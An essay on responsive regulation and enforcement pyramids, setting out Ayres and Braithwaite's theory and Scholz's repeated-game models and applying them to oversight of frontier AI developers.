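# Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramids for frontier AI developers

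## The enforcement pyramid and the developers it would govern

Responsive regulation is a theory of how a government agency should enforce rules against businesses. It holds that the agency should match its severity to the firm's behavior, normally trying persuasion first, turning to harsher measures if the firm resists, and returning to persuasion once it complies. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave the theory its name and its best-known form. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they drew the available measures as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the loss of the firm's license at the top.

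The theory grew out of work on coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. In the 2020s, writers on AI policy began to propose similar arrangements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Unlike nursing homes, these companies are few, very large and politically influential, and they can move part of their work to other countries. So it is not obvious that a regulator could escalate from a friendly conversation to revocation, or that the company would believe the threat.

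### Persuasion against punishment

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, regulators and scholars of regulation had been arguing for years about how to get businesses to obey the law. Most working regulators thought persuasion worked, while most scholars thought only the prospect of tough sanctions did. The sociologist Albert Reiss had labeled these positions "compliance" and "deterrence". Academics, conservative economists and radical criminologists alike, saw the regulators' gentleness as evidence of capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Regulators, in turn, thought the academics' toughness showed that they had no idea how to get results.

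Ayres and Braithwaite objected that both camps assumed firms had a single kind of motive. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors, and had met people who fit neither picture. Two nursing homes with dismal standards took a substantial loss to keep caring for residents whose money had run out. A pharmaceutical company kept fairly high standards in a poor country that effectively had no drug regulation. Other managers talked about responsibility but did nothing about it. Often the same person behaved well one month and badly the next.

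If firms are like this, persuasion alone fails whenever a firm is calculating. A company that wants to save money and knows the inspector will only ever talk has no reason to spend money on compliance.

There are several arguments against relying on punishment alone. Prosecution is expensive, and a mine inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend more time in court than in mines. It also insults people who were trying to do the right thing, who then tend to stop policing themselves. One nursing home administrator complained of inspectors from another agency who "always assume the worst". Firms that expect punishment share methods of legal resistance and look for loopholes. Officials close the loopholes with ever more specific rules, and inspectors end up checking small, visible violations while larger failures go unnoticed. And where technology changes faster than anyone can write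 rules, as is particularly true of AI, the regulator has to rely on firms' willingness to follow the purpose of a rule whose details are out of date.

Ayres and Braithwaite also repeat an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they illustrate how much of the punishment in the theory is meant to assure the willing majority that they are not fools for complying.

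The regulator therefore needs a rule for when to switch. Ayres and Braithwaite took one from game theory called tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It is appealing because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what motivates a given firm. The regulator treats a responsible firm as responsible and makes cheating expensive for a calculating one. Ayres and Braithwaite even claimed that the proportions of the two types do not affect the choice of strategy, though the exceptions they list weaken this strong claim.

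### From persuasion to revocation

Their example pyramid has six levels, each with a single kind of response. A level's width represents its share of enforcement activity, so nearly all enforcement happens at the base. There, an inspector points out a problem and appeals to something the manager already claims to care about. Nursing home inspectors would tell managers that everyone in the room wanted better care for the residents, sometimes without believing it. One inspector explained to Braithwaite that no owner would reply that only profits mattered.

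If talk fails, the agency sends a warning letter, which costs it almost nothing. A firm that ignores the letter faces a civil penalty, a sum of money the agency can obtain without a criminal conviction. The next step is criminal prosecution, which threatens reputations as well as money. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had suffered financially from the publicity, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies'.

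Above prosecution, the agency moves from deterring violations to stopping the business, by closing a plant or temporarily suspending the firm's license. At the top of the pyramid, it permanently revokes the license, which Ayres and Braithwaite call corporate capital punishment. If a firm reforms, the regulator moves back down to persuasion and treats the firm as if its law-abiding side had always been the real one.

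These levels are only an illustration, and an agency can build a pyramid with little formal power. Scott points out in *The regulatory state and beyond* that the responses at the base are often discretionary and appear in no statute. Britain's prisons inspectorate, ombudsman and National Audit Office had no formal power to sanction the public bodies they oversaw. They gave advice, sometimes issued warnings, and then went to the press.

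Ayres and Braithwaite use a diagram to explain why an agency that can revoke a license, the most frightening sanction, would also want five milder ones. Suppose there are five offenses, A to E, in rising order of seriousness, and the law provides only two punishments, X and Y, which the public considers suitable for C and D. Both punishments are too harsh for A and B, so officials cannot politically impose them, and firms can commit those offenses unpunished. Both are too lenient for E, so a company may gain more from committing it than any available sanction can take away. The law therefore needs at least three more sanctions, to cover A, B and E.

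The diagram presents an argument and contains no data, but the authors point to the same pattern in criminal justice. If the penalty for rape is death, juries that find this excessive will not convict. If prison is mandatory for drunk driving, many police officers will not make arrests. Similarly, a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air can use it only in the most extraordinary cases, and the station's owners can work this out.

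Scott calls an arrangement with a large gap between warnings and the next available sanction a "broken pyramid", and suspects it may be even worse than having no formal sanctions. Scott cites Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 as an example of a well-built pyramid. The Irish regulator can issue a compliance notice, obtain a written undertaking, seek a prohibition order or demand a fixed payment before a case reaches a criminal court.

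A pyramid with many levels can also reduce what a firm gains by stalling. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a firm may do well to resist a rule even when obeying it would be worth the cost. If the agency is going to negotiate anyway, holding out postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that this works only if the regulator doesn't escalate while the firm waits. A regulator with a full pyramid can raise penalties and inspect more often with each delay, until stalling costs the firm more than it saves.

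### A pyramid for the whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for a whole industry instead of a single firm, and its levels are styles of regulation instead of penalties. The base is self-regulation, in which the state settles the goal with the industry and lets firms decide how to meet it. This costs taxpayers and companies the least if it works. If firms abuse the freedom, the state can move to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the regulator enforces them when the firm does not. The next level is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the government writes the rules and officials decide whether to punish a breach. At the top level, officials must punish breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army burning the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat.

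Each step up the pyramid gives the state more power to compel firms and makes regulation more rigid and hostile. Firms therefore share an interest in keeping their industry near the base, and a trade association may discipline a member whose conduct threatens to bring on a harsher regime. A company that behaved well can still end up under tougher rules because a competitor did not. One firm's good conduct might affect the outcome in an industry of half a dozen firms, though it would hardly do so in an industry of thousands.

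Here too the levels are open to change. The authors mention a version that ends in licensing and then taxes on harm.

### Severe powers, rarely used

A regulator with a tall pyramid could easily come to rely on constant threats, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought would undermine the pyramid. They adopted from psychology a principle of minimal sufficiency, which holds that the least forceful response that secures compliance best preserves a firm's own motive to comply. The evidence for it came largely from experiments on children and college students. The psychologist Ann Boggiano and colleagues, writing in 1987, counted more than fifty studies of how outside incentives affect people's later interest in a task. When people felt controlled by a reward, a deadline or surveillance, they tended to lose motivation once it was gone. Parents and students mostly believed the opposite, that larger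 rewards build more lasting commitment.

None of the participants in those experiments was running a company. A board that answers to shareholders may have no inner motive of this kind to preserve, so applying the laboratory results to companies depends on Braithwaite's observation that individual managers do have such motives.

Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the principle with a taxpayer called Smith. While filling out a tax return, Smith thinks of a way to cheat, briefly imagines trouble with the tax office, and, without calculating the odds, drops the idea because cheating is wrong. When an auditor later finds an honest mistake and treats Smith as a criminal, Smith fights back. Had the auditor assumed a misunderstanding, Smith would more likely have apologized and paid. On this view, a threat works best when everyone knows of it and nobody mentions it. Their example of getting this wrong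 is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose inspectors, they say, constantly handed out petty fines with no serious penalty to back them up.

Some firms respond to neither persuasion nor deterrence. Inspectors told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government close them down. Other firms may profit so much from a violation that no fine would deter them. For these cases the pyramid needs incapacitative sanctions, which prevent the harmful conduct instead of making it expensive. Examples include suspending or revoking a license and moving residents out of a nursing home. The regulator uses these sanctions after appeals to the firm's sense of responsibility, and then to its self-interest, have failed.

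Together, these ideas describe what Ayres and Braithwaite call a "benign big gun", a regulator that holds very severe powers and rarely uses them. They hypothesize that cooperative regulation is more likely to succeed when the regulator follows a tit-for-tat strategy, has a graded range of responses, and can impose a severe sanction at the top of that range. On this view, the harsher the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, the more regulation can happen through cooperation at its base.

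The phrase came from a survey of Australian agencies. For *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), Grabosky and Braithwaite approached 101 bodies that regulated business and interviewed senior officers at 96. Both researchers attended every interview, most of which took place in 1984. They coded each agency's habits and used a program to group similar agencies based on 39 variables, including the number of convictions, the size of fines, whether inspectors gave warning of a visit, and whether the agency named offenders in its annual report.

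Seventeen agencies were in the benign big gun group. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank or seize its gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could cancel a television license, and the oil and gas regulators of Victoria and Western Australia could shut down a rig. The core members of the group never, or hardly ever, used such powers. A lawyer for a consumer association described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

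This is weak evidence for the theory. Grabosky and Braithwaite concede that five of the seventeen, among them the Patents Office and a food inspectorate, make little theoretical sense in the group. One of the 39 variables also recorded whether an agency had enormous powers over companies' finances that it threatened to use but never used, which is nearly the definition of a benign big gun. The group did hold up across several kinds of analysis, but that variable made it easier for the program to find.

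More importantly, the study recorded what agencies did, not whether firms obeyed. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the data cannot measure how effective the agencies were, and they treat the pairing of soft speech with big sticks as a basis for speculation. Braithwaite had acknowledged the same limit in a 1989 seminar paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, and asked for fieldwork.

There are other explanations for the gentleness. Ayres and Braithwaite report from the same survey that agencies tended to be more cooperative when they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. A central bank might regulate gently for those reasons, whatever powers it held. Grabosky and Braithwaite also thought that many of the 96 agencies had no real strategy. A third had not prosecuted anyone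 in the previous three years.

A regulator's actual power may matter less than how powerful it appears. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that they worked hard to make prosecution sound terrible, although courts imposed trivial fines. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff could last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined firm could expose it. An agency with real powers can also damage its own image. In 1987 the Broadcasting Tribunal's chairman called the agency a "toothless tiger" because of some gaps in its legislation, and newspapers used the phrase in headlines.

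### The limits conceded in 1992

Starting with persuasion makes sense only if the regulator and the firm will meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that in a one-off encounter, such as with a customs offender from abroad, a firm that cares only about money will cheat every time. But they argue that the state could not afford to punish every such offense. It can punish the most serious ones, and for the rest it may do better to ask willing offenders to repair the harm.

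Ayres and Braithwaite also concede that persuasion and fines both fail on firms that do not respond rationally. Braithwaite never met such a firm in the nursing home fieldwork, though some inspectors said they had. Ayres and Braithwaite think these firms are rare and hard to identify in advance, so trying persuasion first may still be the best policy, as long as an incapacitative sanction is available. This reasoning depends on how much damage a firm can do before the agency learns whether persuasion works, and they warn that irrational firms may do the most damage. The feared risks of frontier AI include large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, so a developer could cause great harm during that trial period.

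Some sanctions are also too drastic to use. A full pyramid gives officials other options, but it does not make the most severe one any easier to use. If a company comes to believe that revocation is politically impossible, the strongest sanction that can still deter it is the one below revocation, whatever the statute provides.

*Responsive Regulation* remarks in passing that its six levels might suit workplace safety, environmental protection or nursing homes, but would be inapplicable to banking. It gives no reason. The Reserve Bank was one of the clearest benign big guns in the Australian survey, so the remark can hardly mean that the whole approach fails for banks. The point seems to be that banks need different levels. This matters here because people who design oversight for AI developers often take bank supervision as their model.

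An agency with discretion to move firms up and down the pyramid can favor its friends and persecute its enemies. Ayres and Braithwaite want courts and legislatures to limit that discretion. They also propose tripartism, which gives a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to enforce.

### Frontier AI developers in late 2026

Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also lists xAI and names ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as the largest Chinese developers. Cost keeps the number down. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a frontier system takes hundreds of millions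 or billions of dollars to produce, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that energy and specialized expertise are also scarce.

Few companies have grown as fast as the two largest specialists, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to calculations in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. By the end of October, Anthropic's rate alone was about $81 billion, according to the securities filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion a year and values each company at close to or above $1.2 trillion.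 The American companies earn about ten times as much from AI as Chinese developers, according to Duprey (2026) in *Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO Is Nov. 19*.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought it worth reporting that the US workplace safety agency assessed fourteen penalties above $1 million in President Reagan's second term. At its October rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes.

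Proposals for graded oversight of frontier AI developers start from the fact that there are few of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that if only a handful need close attention, few firms bear the cost of complying and the regulator can examine each one promptly and thoroughly. It also notes that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and know it earlier, and that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires it. This is a practical reason to keep relations cooperative, because regulators who need a company's engineers to explain its systems will learn less from them in court.

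Another argument is that fixed rules become outdated. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released the same year, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They conclude that the law should cover companies rather than particular models, for example based on a company's total spending on AI research. This suits the pyramid, since a regulator can respond to a company's record only if it regulates the company.

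Proposals for regulating AI look similar to the enforcement pyramid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) covers options from self-regulation, to publicly naming and fining violators, to licensing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends close oversight of how frontier developers follow broad safety principles, perhaps with some regulators permanently stationed in their offices, and a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI systems. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws explicitly on responsive regulation and suggests a cycle in which regulators detect violations, choose a response, enforce it, assess the result and adjust. But a permanent inspectorate for half a dozen firms in one industry would have most of the features associated with gentle enforcement in Australia.

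The most detailed recent design is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, the government would set minimum standards for the frameworks, and federal examiners would check the frameworks and whether developers follow them. This arrangement is close to enforced self-regulation. A standing team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would do part of the examining. The design would protect developers from penalties if they correct their own filing errors in good faith, but not if they knowingly make false statements.

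How much of the danger comes from a few companies is debatable. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues that they are the right first target because they reach each new level of capability before others do and their spending is easy to observe. It also warns that the capability spreads to smaller developers through openly released models and techniques for copying a strong model's abilities into a cheaper one. A regulator could therefore work well with every company on its list and still miss a dangerous developer that isn't on it.

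The top tier of ARI's design is an emergency order to halt the development or use of a dangerous model, or to recall one already in service. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To extend it, the court must find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is an incapacitative sanction, but it applies to a model or an activity and leaves the company in business. An official therefore seems much more likely to sign such an order than to revoke the license of a company worth a trillion dollars.

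## The repeated game behind tit-for-tat regulation

A firm that cares only about money has no obvious reason to obey a regulator that opens with persuasion. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) argued that it can have a reason because the two will meet again. He modeled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by taking advantage of the other, but both end up worse off if they both do so than if they had cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite based their case for using tit-for-tat with profit-minded firms on this model, so that part of their case depends on the model's assumptions.

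### A factory and its regulator

In each round of the game, the firm complies or evades. The agency either cooperates by enforcing the rules flexibly or deters by enforcing every rule strictly. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over.

Scholz based the numbers on two air pollution cases in California. In one district, the law required a firm to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, but the firm and the agency agreed on changes to the production process instead. The changes cut emissions by more than the scrubber would have, at a much lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years. It finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. The other two outcomes, in which one side takes advantage of the other, are hypothetical.

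| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million (r); pollution falls by 100 tons (R) | Firm pays $4 million (s); pollution falls by 125 tons (T) |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million (t); pollution falls by 50 tons (S) | Firm pays $3 million (p); pollution falls by 75 tons (P) |

Lowercase letters are the firm's yearly payoffs and capitals are the agency's. The firm gets t, the temptation payoff, when it cheats an agency that trusts it. It gets r, the reward, when both sides cooperate, and p, the punishment, when both sides fight. It gets s, the sucker's payoff, when it pays for the new process and then has to install the scrubber anyway.

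The game is a prisoner's dilemma if t > r > p > s and 2r > s + t, and the same inequalities hold for the capital-letter payoffs. The condition 2r > s + t means that a firm can't do better than steady compliance by alternating between cheating and being punished.

In a single round, the firm should evade, because evading saves it $1 million whatever the agency does. The agency should deter, because deterrence removes another 25 tons whatever the firm does. They therefore end up in the legal battle, although both would prefer the outcome in the top left of the table.

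### How much the future has to matter

If the game repeats and the agency plays tit-for-tat, it deters only in the round after an evasion. The firm's best plan then depends on the continuation probability, w, which is the weight the firm gives the next round relative to the present one. This weight is the chance of a next round multiplied by how much the firm values later money compared with money now. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) works out how large w must be for self-interested players to cooperate.

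A firm that always complies gets r in every round. Each round counts w times as much as the one before, so the total is

r + wr + w²r + … = r/(1 − w).

A firm that always evades gets t once, before the agency reacts, and then p forever. Its total is t + wp/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

w ≥ (t − r)/(t − p).

A firm could also alternate between evading and complying. It would then get t, followed by s (because the agency is still punishing the last evasion when the firm complies), then t again, for a total of (t + ws)/(1 − w²). Complying is at least as good when

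w ≥ (t − r)/(r − s).

Tit-for-tat responds only to the firm's last move, and Axelrod proves that if neither constant evasion nor alternating between evasion and compliance beats constant compliance, no other strategy does. So tit-for-tat sustains compliance when w is at least the larger of the two fractions.

For the California factory, both fractions are 0.5. Scholz took the cost of capital for an average industrial company, which was then 18 to 20 percent, and converted the 20 percent figure into a w of 0.8. On these numbers, all but the most financially pressed firms should comply. To regain the agency's trust, a firm that has already evaded has to comply for one round while the agency is still punishing it, which costs the firm $4 million. Scholz shows that this is worthwhile if w also exceeds (p − s)/(t − p), which is again 0.5.

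An illustrative firm has payoffs of t = 10, r = 6, p = 2 and s = 0, double those in Axelrod's standard example. The fractions are 4/8 = 0.5 and 4/6 = 0.67, so w must be at least 0.67. At w = 0.9, complying is worth 60, alternating about 53 and constant evasion 28. At w = 0.6, alternating is worth 15.6 and complying only 15, so the firm cheats every other round.

An agency can move this threshold. Scholz also describes a hypothetical workplace safety regulator whose firms start with a threshold of 0.67. If the regulator lets cooperative firms use methods that save them 10 percent, the threshold drops to 0.23. Sanctions can lower it about as much, but only if they are smaller for cooperative firms, since adding the same fine to every outcome leaves the threshold unchanged. If the regulator gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but no better at catching evaders, the threshold can rise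 to 0.92, because one benefit of cooperating is avoiding close supervision. Stricter standards also raise it. Axelrod concludes that a standard should be high enough to bring most of the social benefit, but not so high that voluntary compliance collapses.

A high w, the weight of the next round relative to the current one, makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Axelrod proves that constant defection is also stable at any value of w, because a lone cooperator gains nothing against opponents who always defect. A regulator and an industry that start out as enemies could stay that way indefinitely.

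### Violations that stay hidden

In the basic model, both sides learn at the end of each round what the other did. Suppose instead that the agency detects an evasion with probability q in each round, and that once it finds one, it deters the firm permanently. An evading firm gets t until the agency catches it and p from then on. If V is the value of this plan, then

V = t + w[(1 − q)V + qp/(1 − w)].

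Solving for V and comparing it with r/(1 − w) shows that the firm complies when

q ≥ (t − r)(1 − w)/(w(r − p)).

The firm weighs a gain of t − r now against the chance of losing r − p in every later round. The table gives the lowest detection rate that deters the illustrative firm from cheating, first with t = 10 and then with t = 30. The higher value represents a round of cheating that wins a decisive lead over competitors.

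| Temptation (t) | Continuation probability (w) | Lowest sufficient detection rate (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.8 | None (the formula gives 1.5) |

A patient firm with an ordinary temptation to evade complies even if the agency catches only one evasion in nine. If evading could win the firm a decisive lead, the agency has to catch two in three. If the firm is also slightly less patient, no amount of inspection is enough.

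A temptation payoff of 30 also breaks the condition 2r > s + t, so ordinary tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating at every value of w. The firm can cheat, accept one round of punishment, and cheat again, for an average of 15 a round, while an honest firm gets 6. The agency can deter cheating at w = 0.9 only because the punishment in this version never ends. That is a problem for responsive regulation, in which the agency promises to forgive a firm that reforms.

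Harsher penalties would help. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, writes that the largest penalties must outweigh any short-term temptation to cheat. With t = 30, w = 0.8 and an even chance of detection, p would have to fall from 2 to −6 to deter the firm. But if the payoffs are yearly profits, a company that permanently loses its license gets 0 from then on, and fines can take it lower only until it runs out of assets. At p = 0 and w = 0.8, the required detection rate is 1, so even revocation deters this firm only if it is certain to be caught.

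In the 1984 model, Scholz treats uncertainty as a longer round, lasting until the agency knows what the firm did. If a firm values each year at 0.8 of the year before, its w is 0.8 for a one-year round and 0.64 for a two-year round. The illustrative firm with t = 10 needs a w of at least 0.67 to comply, so it complies if the agency finds out within one year and cheats if the agency takes two.

### Whether frontier AI developers fit the model

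A regulator responsible for five to ten frontier AI developers would deal with each constantly, which favors cooperation. Scholz cites Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's finding that the federal workplace safety agency, which relied on deterrence, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites. California's dairy inspectorate, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63. An AI regulator could have several examiners for each company. It could also set a different standard for each developer, while an agency with thousands of dissimilar firms must choose a standard that is too easy for some and too hard for others. Permanent examiners would raise the detection rate but also take away some of the freedom that makes cooperation attractive.

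Firms can also resist together more easily when there are few of them. They can jointly offer to cooperate at a lower standard, and an agency whose only alternative is to fight all of them may do better by accepting. Scholz thought this most likely when an isolated agency regulates a single, well-organized industry that doesn't benefit as a whole from the rules. A frontier AI regulator could easily be in that position, although developers might benefit from rules that reassured their customers.

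Competition between developers can raise t and lower w at the same time. A company that expects its next model to put it far ahead is strongly tempted to skip a safety test that would delay the release. A company that is running out of money has little reason to worry about next year's inspection. Scholz cites research he did with Syng Rhee in which firms that had fallen behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments might quickly go from patient to desperate if investors lost confidence in it.

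The game may also end. Axelrod explains that if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A developer that expected to build a system powerful enough to put it beyond regulation would be in a similar position. It wouldn't know the date, so it might still have some reason to cooperate, but w would fall. Suppose the developer values next year's money at 85 percent of this year's and sees a 25 percent chance that the regulator will no longer matter by then. Its w is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, just under the illustrative threshold. A developer that expected a new government to weaken the regulator would also have a lower w, and so less reason to cooperate even before the change happened.

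AI developers' violations are also harder to see than a missing scrubber. If a developer cuts short a test for dangerous capabilities, outsiders may have to rely on the company's records and staff to find out. Scholz notes that when inspectors can't observe compliance directly, they judge a firm by signs such as its managers' attitudes and the general state of the plant. A developer with pleasant, competent safety staff might pass such an inspection while hiding a serious violation.

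The best reply is that cooperation uncovers violations. Ayres and Braithwaite report that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff. Coal mine safety directors would take inspectors aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on the fix. Inspectors who arrived acting like police learned much less. So q depends partly on how the agency behaves, and an agency that switches to deterrence may find it harder to detect the next violation. Employees at AI companies could give similar tips if they know about a violation and disapprove of it.

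Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty, because tit-for-tat lets every evader cheat once before the regulator responds. The California agency loses only 25 tons of pollution reduction if it trusts a determined evader in the first year. It gains 25 tons every year by trusting a firm that is willing to cooperate, which adds up to 125 tons if the agency's own w is 0.8. Opening with trust is therefore worthwhile if at least one firm in six is willing to cooperate. If, purely for illustration, the loss from misplaced trust were 500 times as large, about 99 percent of firms would have to be cooperative. In an industry of six, the agency would then have to be nearly certain that every firm would cooperate.

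Scholz observed in 1997 that companies usually learn an innovation's commercial value long before anyone knows its harms. This is an argument for checking before the harm can happen, and Scholz gave the approval of prescription drugs before sale as one response. An AI regulator could require approval for the few steps whose consequences nobody could undo, and use tit-for-tat for failures it can correct.

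Learning to cooperate also takes time. In the 1984 model, firms mostly follow routines, reconsider them occasionally, and copy more successful competitors. Scholz warns that this process may never settle if technology, rules and political leadership keep changing. Frontier AI changes so fast that the game could change before a developer has learned to cooperate in it.

### Misread moves

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose the firm plays tit-for-tat too, and the agency once mistakes compliance for evasion. The agency deters in the next round, while the firm is still complying. The firm then retaliates by evading, just as the agency goes back to cooperating, and the agency retaliates in the round after that. With the illustrative payoffs, the firm alternates between 0 and 10, for an average of 5 instead of 6. A second mistake at the wrong moment leaves the firm evading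 and the agency deterring in every round, and the firm gets 2 a round.

A firm that cared only about money could end the cycle by accepting one undeserved punishment and continuing to comply, but people often don't react that way, as the example of the taxpayer Smith suggests. Scholz argued in 1997 that moderate penalties help. If the agency responds to doubtful evidence with a warning or a small penalty, a mistake does less damage and the two sides recover sooner. This is a good reason for the pyramid to have several levels, even if the top one is severe enough to deter everyone.

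Regulators sometimes punish cooperative firms even when they haven't misread the firms' conduct. After a well-publicized disaster, an agency under public pressure may crack down on every firm, including those with good records. A single aggressive prosecutor can also destroy a firm's reason to cooperate with its other regulators. American AI developers answer to both state and federal authorities, so no single agency can promise them forgiveness from the others.

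An agency should respond to hidden violations with lasting punishment, but it also needs to be forgiving because moves can be misread. Scholz considers a compromise in which the agency permanently stops cooperating with a firm once its record of minor evasions passes a limit. This would discourage petty cheating, but a blacklisted firm would have no reason to reform.

### Firms that gain by delay

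In the game, Langbein and Kerwin's point about stalling is that a firm gets t in each round it negotiates and r once it settles. Because t is larger than r, the firm gains by stalling unless each round of delay reduces its payoff by at least t − r, a difference of 4 in the ordinary illustration and 24 when a decisive lead is at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite's reply, that the regulator should escalate while the firm waits, works only if the penalties grow that quickly.

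An agency could instead negotiate for a while and then punish permanently. If the firm gets n unpunished rounds before the punishment starts, it still prefers to comply when wⁿ ≥ (t − r)/(t − p). With t = 10, the agency can wait up to six rounds at w = 0.9 and three at w = 0.8. With t = 30 and w = 0.9, it can wait only one. If a round is the time between one major model and the next, a single court appeal could easily last longer than that.

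### Vindictive regulators

The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that a player might do better to answer each defection with several of its own. In an endless game, this vindictive version of tit-for-tat does badly because two provoked players punish each other more and more. But Goodin argued that social life is a series of separate episodes. Players can get even within an episode, drop their grudges when it ends, and remember who is dangerous to cross. Much regulation has this form. An Australian nursing home, for example, would go through an inspection, a draft report, an agreed plan and some follow-up visits, and then not see the inspectors for a year or two.

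Ayres and Braithwaite accept that regulation often comes in episodes, but doubt that business executives give up grudges so easily. They also think a state that keeps punishing a firm after it has started to comply will lose legitimacy, and with it the voluntary compliance of others. They would instead escalate patiently against one persistent cheat, with plenty of warning, and let the rest of the industry hear about it. Axelrod likewise notes that governments often spend far more on pursuing a tax evader than they recover, to keep a reputation for toughness. But when two players both try to build such a reputation, they can end up in a long series of mutual punishments. A trillion-dollar developer facing its first new regulator might well fight to protect its own reputation.

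A long but temporary punishment can also deter. If t = 30, w = 0.9 and detection is certain, the agency can deter the firm by holding it at p = 2 for eleven rounds and then forgiving it. With a harsher punishment of −6 a round, three rounds are enough. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a similar idea from the economist Dilip Abreu, in which a short, painful penalty leads back to normal relations sooner if the offender cooperates with it. Their example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct.

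### Why cooperation and capture grow together

In the Australian survey, agencies that had close and repeated contact with their firms tended to enforce gently. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that theories of cooperation and of capture both predict this pattern. Repeated contact raises w, which should increase cooperation. But it also gives a firm time to find out whether an official is corruptible, and gives both sides more to gain from a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to police corruption, which is more common in vice squads, where officers deal with the same offenders for years, than among burglary investigators. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether gentle enforcement reflects healthy cooperation or capture.

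Capture changes the agency's payoffs. In the pollution example, suppose industry's political support for gentle enforcement is worth as much to the agency as 26 tons of pollution reduction. Scholz shows that the agency then does better by cooperating whatever the firm does, so the firm evades in every round. Pressure from environmental groups could instead make the agency punish everyone, which would also end cooperation.

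Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight an agency places on the firm's interests instead of its own goals. They argue that some sympathy is useful, because an agency that cares about a firm's costs is less tempted to harass a firm that complies. Too much sympathy leads the agency to stop punishing cheats, and this can happen before the benefit appears. If both sides have the illustrative payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, the agency starts to tolerate cheating at a weight of 0.2 but loses the temptation to harass compliant firms only at 0.4. If cheating is worth 30 to the firm instead of 10, the agency tolerates it at a weight of about 0.07. An official who came to see a developer's lead as a national asset might reach that weight without a bribe or the promise of a job.

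The usual protections against capture are rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion and having one agency cover many industries. All three weaken the continuing relationship that makes tit-for-tat work, so Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism instead.

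## Objections from regulatory theory and law

Some critics think responsive regulation can make enforcement as weak as regulatory capture does, even when officials are honest and don't side with the firms they regulate. They argue that governments adopt the gentle parts of the approach and neglect the rest.

### Gentle enforcement on a shrinking budget

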